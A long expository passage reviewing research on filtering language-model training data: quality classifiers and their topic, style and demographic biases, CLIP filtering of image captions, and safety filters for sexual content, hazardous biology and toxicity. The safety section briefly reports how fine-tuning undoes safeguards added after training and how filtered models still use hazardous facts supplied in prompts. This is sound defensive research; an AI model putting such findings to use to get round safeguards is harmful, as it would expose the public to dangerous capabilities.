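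The other classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). They built a testbed that keeps the model and training procedure fixed and changes only the data, so that researchers can compare filters fairly. The best classifier they tried was a simple one, built with the text classification library fastText, that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. According to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the classifier's reference set combined instructions and answers from the OpenHermes dataset with high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Most of that set was output from OpenAI's GPT-4. This classifier does fit the ratio account, since its makers trained it to separate a reference set from web text.

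Su and colleagues ran the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on one snapshot of Common Crawl. Together the classifiers selected 11.4 million documents, but they agreed on only 10.1% of these. DCLM's classifier alone chose 54.4%, and FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35.4%. The two selections shared only 368 of their top 1,000 websites, ranked by number of documents. FineWeb-Edu's top twenty included Britannica, NASA and several dictionaries, while DCLM's included LiveJournal, IMDb and a fan fiction site.

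The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers select very different pages, but Su and colleagues got similar scores when they trained models with 8 billion parameters on each selection, using pages from 13 snapshots. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave 55.4% and DCLM's 56.0%. In a similar test of the released datasets, the scores were 42.9% and 53.4%. Most of that larger gap must come from something other than the classifiers, such as how the two teams extracted text or removed duplicates, so comparing finished datasets is a poor way to compare the classifiers used to build them.

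To find out what each classifier selects, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built a tool called WebOrganizer. They wrote definitions of 24 topics and 24 formats and had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct label sample pages. They then trained small classifiers to copy the labels and applied them to 200 billion tokens of web text that had already been through rules and duplicate removal. From this text, each quality classifier selected its top 30 billion tokens. The table gives a category's share of the text, in percent, before and after selection:

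| Topic or format | Web text | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

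Both classifiers raised the share of science and health pages and lowered the share of sports and product pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier shifted the mix more, roughly quadrupling the share of science and cutting that of entertainment, sports and games by about four-fifths. DCLM's raised the shares of games, comment sections and creative writing, which FineWeb-Edu's lowered. These differences fit how the classifiers were built. FineWeb-Edu's rates pages for classroom value, so it gives a low score to a page about a video game. DCLM's was built with a reference set full of conversational explanations, which resemble a good discussion thread.

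### How much of the gain comes from topic and format

A classifier might help by changing the mix of topics and formats, or by choosing better documents within each category. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues calculated the mix that each classifier produced, then built a training set with the same mix but picked the documents within each category at random. If a model trained on this set did as well as one trained on the classifier's selection, the mix would account for the whole gain.

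They trained models of about 1 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks:

| Training data | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of web text | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Classifier's topic mix only | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Classifier's format mix only | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Classifier's topic and format mix | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Classifier's own selection | 54.2% | 55.1% |

Copying FineWeb-Edu's topic and format mix recovered 84% of its average gain. Copying the mix from DCLM's classifier recovered 35%, so most of that classifier's gain came from its choice of documents within each category. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the DCLM classifier may respond to properties their categories don't capture, such as misspellings or factual errors, but they didn't test this. Another explanation, consistent with the ratio account, is that the classifier favours text phrased like a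 chatbot's answers.

The percentages are less precise than they look. FineWeb-Edu's total gain is only 2.6 points, so a 0.3-point change in one average would move the 84% by more than ten percentage points. The contrast is smaller on MMLU alone, where the mix recovered 73% of FineWeb-Edu's gain and 56% of DCLM's.

FineWeb-Edu's scores can still help choose documents within a category, despite the 84% figure. In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues chose the mix of categories themselves. They trained 512 very small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. A model trained on this mix, with documents picked at random within each category, averaged 54.6%, slightly better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu's own selection. Picking the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored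 highest within each category raised the average to 56.2%.

Filtering can lower a model's scores on tasks that depend on the removed text. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 56.0% on HellaSwag, compared with 57.5% for one trained on a random sample, even though it did much better on MMLU. A filter tuned to either test would seem to select poor text when evaluated on the other, because the two tests favor different mixes. The mix that best suited HellaSwag had more home, hobby and fashion pages and far more tutorials, while the one that best suited MMLU had over six times the usual share of science.

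Both classifiers also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Wettig and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is derived from loss and is again better when lower. It was 12.1 for the random sample, 14.0 for DCLM's selection and 14.7 for FineWeb-Edu's. Copying only the mix of topics and formats raised it to at most 12.9. Selecting individual documents by score evidently changes more than the data's topics and formats.

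### Facts or presentation

One such property is style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told the model to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each document with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers that Su and colleagues had built.

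All three classifiers scored the rewritten versions higher on average. FineWeb-Edu's mean score rose the least, from 1.19 to 1.49. The paper's summary reports that rewriting would reverse FineWeb-Edu's decision for about 7% of documents, but its detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of the other two classifiers.

Six or seven percent matters because these filters pass so little text. In Su and colleagues' tests, FineWeb-Edu's classifier passed about 8% of web text. If every web page were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, the amount of text that passes could grow by more than half without adding any new facts.

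One of the documents, a chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea, scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which has a heading and refers to the reviewer as "a user", scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu's filter rounded scores to whole numbers, so the formal version would pass as a 3, although it seems to teach a schoolchild nothing that the original didn't.

Still, some sensitivity to style is deliberate. Llama was instructed to award points for clear, coherent writing in the original ratings, and a tidy version of a messy page may well be better to learn from. The test can't distinguish a preference for clearer writing from a bias towards text that looks like an encyclopedia. People could exploit such a bias to get text into training sets, and it would affect whose writing gets through, since style varies between groups of writers.

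Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the ratings such classifiers learn from. They had master's students rate 100 documents, three students per document, using the instructions FineWeb-Edu's makers had given Llama. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The sample came from documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller. But a classifier trained on generous ratings will also score documents generously, even if it predicts those ratings accurately.

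### What the filters buy, and sampling within topics

Developers use quality classifiers despite these problems because the gains are large. In Li and colleagues' testbed, changing the details of the filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%, with the same architecture and amount of training. Li and colleagues then trained a model of that size on 2.6 trillion tokens of their filtered data. It scored 64%, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, a slightly larger model from Meta that took 6.6 times as much computation to train. A developer without a filter would need more computing power to get a comparable improvement.

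Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking training data. A defender of these classifiers can therefore accept that they don't measure quality in any deep sense. The defender would judge a filter by how well models trained on its output perform, rather than by whether the selected text looks good to people or resembles a reference set.

That argument depends on which benchmarks are used. MMLU and ARC use exam-style questions, so a model trained on text filtered for that style is likely to do well on them. Some of the gain may also come from classifiers giving high scores to pages that contain the test questions. The same filter can look harmful on a different test, such as HellaSwag, and benchmark averages don't measure how the model will do on the kinds of writing the filter removed.

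Strict filters also leave too little unique text for long training runs. The filters for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each removed around 90% of the data, and Su and colleagues report that about 80% of what remained was near-duplicates. That left roughly 0.2 trillion unique tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 1 trillion in DCLM, while developers were already training models on 15 trillion. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes.

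Su and colleagues combined three classifiers, DCLM's and two of their own. They gave each document the highest of its three ranks, so a page needed to do well with only one classifier. This raised the share of text that counted as high quality to 25%, from 8% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 11% with DCLM's. Models trained on the larger selection did as well or slightly better, averaging 59.4% on nine benchmarks, against 59.0% and 58.4% for models trained on the smaller ones. Much of the text each classifier discarded was apparently as useful as the text it kept.

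The older, simpler rules had been discarding good text too. In Su and colleagues' pipeline, these rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. When the researchers exempted highly rated documents from the rules, the MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%. They assembled 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages. An 8-billion-parameter model that got almost half of its 15 trillion training tokens from this collection scored 70.3% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3%.

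Another remedy is to stop a single threshold from deciding the mix of topics. Wettig and colleagues fixed the share of each topic and format and used the quality score only to choose documents within each category, so each category in effect had its own threshold. Compared with a single threshold, this raised the average benchmark score from 54.2% to 56.2% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% for DCLM's. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the HellaSwag score rose from 56.0% to 62.5%. Wettig and colleagues had chosen the mix with HellaSwag in mind, so that gain was to be expected, but six of the seven benchmarks they hadn't targeted also improved.

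The Olmo 3 team applied a similar idea to the training mix for its open model. It sorted web pages by topic, decided how much each topic should contribute, and sampled by quality within each topic, so that higher-scoring pages appeared more often and some of the best appeared more than once. A page about football is then ranked against other pages about sport, not against physics lessons, and a topic with a low average score no longer loses most of its pages. Developers can also inspect and change each topic's share separately from the quality scores. Sampling within topics does less to reduce a classifier's preference for certain styles, because a match report written like an encyclopedia entry can still outrank a fan's account of the same game.

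## Whose writing the text filters remove

People write about different subjects and in different styles, so a filter that favours encyclopedic prose or pages about science also changes whose writing a model learns from. This effect is hard to measure because most web pages carry no reliable information about their authors, so researchers have looked for collections where they can find out something about the writers.

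### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that newspapers at 1,410 US high schools published online between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's address to look up public statistics on its size and type, how rural its county was, and the home values and share of college graduates in its ZIP code.

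They then rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. The positive examples were equal parts Wikipedia, books, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The negative examples were a random sample of the web, as with the classifiers in the previous section.

Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, and so did larger schools. Since these traits tend to occur together, the researchers used a regression on 968 schools to separate them. A one-point rise in a newspaper's average score (on a scale of 0 to 100) went with any one of the following:

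- a county population that was 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with college degrees
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

Each effect is modest, but they add up. If one school's county is 50 points more urban than another's, and its ZIP code has 34 points more graduates and homes worth four times as much, the regression predicts a gap of about 7.5 points between the schools. Together, the school and neighbourhood traits accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools.

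Subject matter made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports 25 points higher. Articles written in the first or second person scored 5 points lower.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. They found no significant difference in score between articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and articles from unreliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning novels and nonfiction, and lower than a collection of amateur fan fiction. A classifier that uses only words and short phrases can't check facts, and a filter meant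 to remove junk doesn't need to rank poems against novels, so these mismatches matter mostly if people treat the score as a judgment of quality.

The study measured articles' scores, not how many articles a filter would remove. When GPT-3's developers filtered pages, a lower score made a page less likely to be included but did not rule it out. The sample covers only schools that used one website template, and it leaves out schools without the resources to publish online.

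### Ten million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, covered far more writers by using what website owners say about themselves. They searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl for sites with an "about" or "bio" page and collected 10.3 million. They used that page for information on the owner and ran the filters on one other page, picked at random from the same site.

To find each site's topic, the researchers had an algorithm sort the "about" pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. For occupations, they trained a language model on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to pick out statements such as "I am a designer". For location, they used a program to match place names to countries, then assigned each site to the country its page mentioned most. A hand check of 200 pages suggested that the assigned country was right for 91% of sites. The researchers didn't try to identify race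 or gender, which people state less often on such pages.

They tested ten filters. Four were language identifiers, four were quality classifiers with different reference sets, and one scored pages by how well a simple model of Wikipedia text could predict them. The tenth was a set of rules from Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The Gopher rules remove pages with fewer than 50 words, pages with a lot of repetition, and pages that contain fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". There are other rules, but these three types removed the most pages. The table gives the percentage of pages that the rules removed, and the percentage that broke each type of rule (a page can break several):

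| Topic of the website | Removed | Length | Repetition | Too few common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 19 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Blogs | 19 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Medicine | 21 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Food and restaurants | 32 | 24 | 14 | 11 |
| Art and galleries | 35 | 28 | 16 | 13 |
| Furniture and jewelry | 42 | 32 | 23 | 16 |
| Women's fashion | 47 | 33 | 25 | 20 |

Removal rates varied almost as widely by occupation, from 16% for counsellors to 42% for jewelry designers. They varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. The Gopher rules removed 28% of organisations' pages and 26% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors.

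Many of the removed pages had little text. The length rule alone caught 33% of fashion pages and 13% of law pages. When the researchers read a sample from heavily filtered topics, they found lists of product names and specifications, on pages that had probably relied on pictures. Dropping a photo gallery with 30 words of text removes almost nothing useful for training a language model. The table also counts pages rather than words. Since many of the removed pages are short, the rules probably removed well under 47% of fashion writing.

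That doesn't account for all the losses. Su and colleagues found that simple rules of this kind also discard text that quality classifiers rate highly. And the school newspapers contained full articles, so a lack of text can't explain why rural schools scored lower than urban ones with similar home values and education levels.

For the quality classifiers, Lucy and colleagues examined what happens when a developer keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages or removes only the bottom 10%. If topic and occupation made no difference, about 10% of each group's pages would be kept or removed. The classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set put 26% of pages from research and university sites in the top 10%. The one that used pages linked from Reddit put 32% of news pages and 43% of game developers' pages there. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier put 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom 10%.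 Pages from people in less prestigious occupations tended to get lower scores, but the link was weak.

When the researchers put topic, continent, page length and type of owner into one regression, many topics had stronger effects on the quality scores than the owner's continent or type did. Much of the difference between groups of writers therefore seems to come from what they write about. Sampling by quality within each topic, as the Olmo 3 team did, should reduce that part of the difference. It would help less with a gap like the one between schools, whose newspapers had broadly similar content.

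### English pages that fail an English test

Developers of English-language models usually run a language identifier early in the process, as the Olmo 3 team did. The identifier typically uses short sequences of letters to estimate how likely a page is to be in English. The threshold for the first Llama model was 0.5, lower than the one for Olmo 3.

Such filters remove English pages from some parts of the world more often than from others. CLD2, an identifier used to build a public dataset called the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group about equipment and production that generally scores poorly. But even after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length, pages from Asia had the lowest scores on all four identifiers. They found no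 significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

The low scores came from paragraphs that the identifiers didn't recognise as English. Some were in English but full of product names, personal names or places outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language. For example, a guesthouse in Taiwan might describe its rooms in English and repeat the description in Chinese. The identifier gives the whole page a single score, and if that score is too low, the filter discards the English half along with the Chinese. Scoring paragraphs separately could keep the English half, but paragraphs full of unfamiliar names might still be discarded.

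The true losses are probably larger than these figures, because the study included only pages that scored at least 0.5 on another identifier, fastText. The English pages that fastText misjudged most badly therefore aren't in the data.

Filters can also remove some varieties of English within one country more often than others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in the English associated with white Americans.

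### Pictures and their captions

Models that generate or classify images learn from pictures paired with text, usually the description that a web page supplies in case the picture doesn't load. Many of these descriptions are useless, so developers filter the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors in the same space. A pair passes if its two vectors are close enough together. Developers used this method to build the LAION datasets, which were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

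In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs from a public collection called CommonPool and kept the 30% with the highest scores. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the descriptions were in English, and 48% of those passed. At these rates, English would make up about 57% of the filtered data, and the pass rate for all other languages together would be about 20%. CLIP learned from English descriptions, so it may give a low score even to an accurate description in Japanese.

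The filter also changed who appears in the pictures. Hong and colleagues had Amazon's face analysis software guess the gender and age of people in 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. There were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Pictures of older women and younger men passed the filter less often than others, as did pairs whose descriptions contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender".

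These labels are rough. Software misjudges some groups' faces more often than others', and the researchers had to drop the keywords "black" and "white" because they mostly described clothes. Hong and colleagues also caution that the differences don't prove CLIP responds to identity itself. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites that write careful descriptions, and a fair test of whether text matches a picture would also pass more of those pictures. Whatever the cause, filtering reduces these groups' share of the data, so a model trained on it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

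### English classifiers in other languages

For most languages, developers lack the rated examples or reference sets needed to train a quality classifier. Researchers have been adapting classifiers from languages that have this data. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, then scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They trained a small network to predict those scores from a vector representing the original page, so the finished classifier can score a page without translating it.

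The researchers kept the top 10% of pages in each language separately, so the filter couldn't remove whole languages. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on English and 20 other languages. The version based on FineWeb-Edu averaged 41.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.5% for models trained on text that had passed only simpler filters.

A classifier can work on a language it wasn't trained on. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to select French text. Its rankings agreed closely with those of a classifier trained on French. Models trained on the Nordic classifier's selection averaged 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's selection and 39.5% without this filtering. The 0.6-point difference between the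 two classifiers isn't reliable, since changing the random sample used to train a classifier moved the French average by 0.8 points. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting formatting, such as Wikipedia markup or the templates of chatbot training data, rather than anything deeper about quality.

Neither team examined whose pages its classifier removed. Benchmark averages wouldn't reveal, for example, whether a Spanish filter kept far more pages from Spain than from Bolivia. Tests translated from English are especially unsuited to finding such losses. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports gains from filtering Romanian text, but it measured them with translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, which were all written in English. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeated training on a small, strictly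 filtered set of German text beat a single pass through a larger set. The paper treats its filtering criteria, such as coherence and factual density, as largely independent of language, though it tested only German.

### What happens to the trained model

Unequal removal doesn't by itself show that a model will behave worse for the people whose writing is missing, since the model may learn enough from the remaining pages. Testing this directly would mean training two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered, then comparing how well they handle writing by the affected groups. Neither Gururangan and colleagues nor Lucy and colleagues did this. Studies that do train models both ways mostly test knowledge and reasoning.

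The evidence of harm is clearest for images. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on up to 100 billion pairs of pictures and text. At that scale, performance levelled off on many Western-centred benchmarks, but tasks involving cultural diversity still gained more from the extra data. They also found that filtering with CLIP may reduce the data's cultural diversity. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on an open image-text dataset, summarises earlier experiments in which keeping only English pairs raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but worsened the models' cultural understanding and their performance for poorer groups.

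For text, the results so far are less worrying, at least for regional knowledge. In Sabolčec and colleagues' experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, the classifier based on FineWeb-Edu raised the score on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages, from 28.2% to 29.1%. The results may differ from those for images because an English-only filter removes every other language entirely, whereas this one kept the best-scoring tenth of each language.

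Turki and colleagues report larger gains on the INCLUDE benchmark, but their reference sets contained questions from INCLUDE itself. Their classifiers were therefore partly selecting text that resembled the test. They also found signs that strict filtering discards regional knowledge. When they kept 15% of French pages instead of 10%, the INCLUDE score rose from 42.2% to 47.3%, the largest gain on any of their eight French benchmarks. In Spanish, the same change added only about 1.5 points.

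A model may do worse on cultural questions if its training text was chosen by a classifier trained only on English. Sabolčec and colleagues compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures. The model scored 59.3% with text chosen by an English-only classifier and 61.6% with text chosen by one trained on all the languages. The researchers conclude that adapting a classifier to many languages doesn't in itself introduce a cultural bias. But every version they compared on CulturalBench finished its training on text chosen by a quality classifier, so the results can't show whether quality filtering itself reduces cultural knowledge. The filters also affected only the last 63 billion tokens of training, after 9.5 trillion tokens that were the same for every version.

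## Safety filters on training data

Unlike quality filters, which discard text that seems unhelpful to learn from, safety filters discard material because of what a model might do after learning from it, such as drawing a pornographic image, insulting a user or explaining how to make a virus more dangerous. Some targets are routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Beam, a recent AI model, removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining data, and that they plan more specific filters for individual harms. Safety filters also remove harmless material, and they don't always make the resulting model safer.

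### The filters behind DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it had filtered the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. The data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and the company wanted to remove those with graphic violence or sexual content. It started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, trained classifiers on them, and looked for mistakes. To find false positives, it set the threshold so that the classifier caught nearly everything harmful along with a lot that was harmless, and had people label the flagged images. Because this couldn't reveal harmful images that the classifier had missed, OpenAI also searched the dataset for images similar to harmful ones it tended to misclassify, and had people label those too.

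OpenAI set the final filter thresholds to favour recall over precision, reasoning that it could teach a model more later but that making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate the company's content policy.

OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit and violent imagery, as intended, but it also produced fewer images of women for some prompts. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

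The filters examined only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions as an independent check. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected two causes. The internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, despite the company's efforts to prevent this.

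By these figures, the ratio of "woman" to "man" in the captions fell by about 9%, which seems too little to explain the change in the pictures of CEOs. Perhaps the filters removed a larger share of the pictures from which the model learned what a female executive looks like, or perhaps the model amplified a small change in its data. Word counts for the whole dataset can't distinguish between these explanations.

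To correct the shift, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had removed disproportionately. This reduced the changes in the frequency of both words to about 1%, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. The correction only restores the original mix, and the unfiltered model also drew more men than women as CEOs. OpenAI treated bias in the original data as a separate and harder problem.

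### Removing hazardous biology

Making a model forget is difficult, and this matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer can't monitor how people use such a model, and users can often undo its safety training with a little extra training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could prevent a model from learning hazardous biology.

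The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. First, they used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The rest could go to a second stage, where a small classifier, ModernBERT, checked them. The researchers had trained it to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text. Because the term search handled most documents, running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

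The researchers combined the stages in two ways. The *strong filter* used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a shorter final phase of training with more scientific text. The *weak filter* handled pretraining documents the same way, but it passed flagged annealing documents to the classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Most of the text came from DCLM, so it had already passed a quality classifier.

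O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data, using the same number of tokens for each. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored well below the model trained on unfiltered data, though some models with safeguards added after training scored lower still.

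The filtered models showed no observable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology. The researchers didn't measure the filter's precision on the training data, but they read a sample of removed documents and concluded that the filter probably had many false positives. Most of the removed annealing documents were scientific papers, often on virology, public health or medicine. Others were about the effects of COVID-19 on the economy or daily life. Even with its second check, the weak filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

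A model trained on this data may know less about the social history of 2020, and a test like HellaSwag wouldn't reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce false positives.

When the researchers retrained the models on text about the removed subject, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as those with the best safeguards added after training. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards, but it didn't restore the knowledge that the filter had kept out. The researchers caution that they didn't try a very large amount of retraining in absolute terms.

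Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could therefore use facts it never learned in training. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. They also suggest that a company running a closed model could take advantage of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

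Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The paper calls it an open question whether findings about language models apply to such models.

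### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards each document as a whole. Suppose a 1,000-word article about indoor farming contains one 40-word passage on food poisoning. A filter for medical content must either let the passage through or throw away 960 words about farming. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) showed that removing only the unwanted tokens keeps more of the useful text.

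The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from their models while preserving biology and everything else. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities, which their models were too small to show even without filtering. They compared two ways of treating medical tokens in the training data. With *loss masking*, the model reads the token but isn't trained to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

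Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a token's label depends on its context. The word "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, and in "insert the catheter" the filter should remove all three words. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. Running this over a whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. Its labels differed from the original ones about 11% of the time.

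The researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at a range of thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models were consistently better at predicting biology papers than the document-filtered ones.

The advantage of removing tokens rather than whole documents grew with model size. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about a thirtieth of the computation used by a document-filtered model to predict medical text equally well. To match a model trained with token removal, it would need less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked common health questions, the models trained with token filtering gave correct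 answers at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one response described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology.

When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a stricter threshold and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens.

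The trend may not continue for much larger models. Rathi and Radford point out that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from material in its prompt.

### Toxicity filters and dialect

Toxic language is harder to define than hazardous biology, which appears in a small share of documents and has a recognisable vocabulary. Many filters use the Perspective API, a Google classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used Perspective scores to filter C4, a public collection of web text, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the filtered text.

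They then had each model continue a set of prompts 25 times. The table gives the average chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, according to the same classifier:

| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

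The filters reduced toxicity, but they also removed a great deal of harmless text. The classifier rated only 0.6% of C4's documents at least as likely to be toxic as not (a score of 0.5 or more). The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, and fewer than one in a hundred of those had scores that high. The model trained on what remained predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Filtering the outputs reduced toxicity more, without removing any training data. When the unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations and a separate classifier selected an acceptable one, the chance of a toxic result fell to 5% for harmless prompts and 31% for toxic ones.

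Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for actresses. Among sentences about ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted those about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened those predictions most. Filtering also widened an existing gap in prediction quality between tweets in African American English and tweets in the English associated with white Americans. This fits the later finding by Deas and colleagues that most filters remove African American Language more often, and here the uneven removal did carry over to the trained model.

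The classifier's bias also affected the evaluation. Human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores it gave to text from heavily detoxified models. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay".

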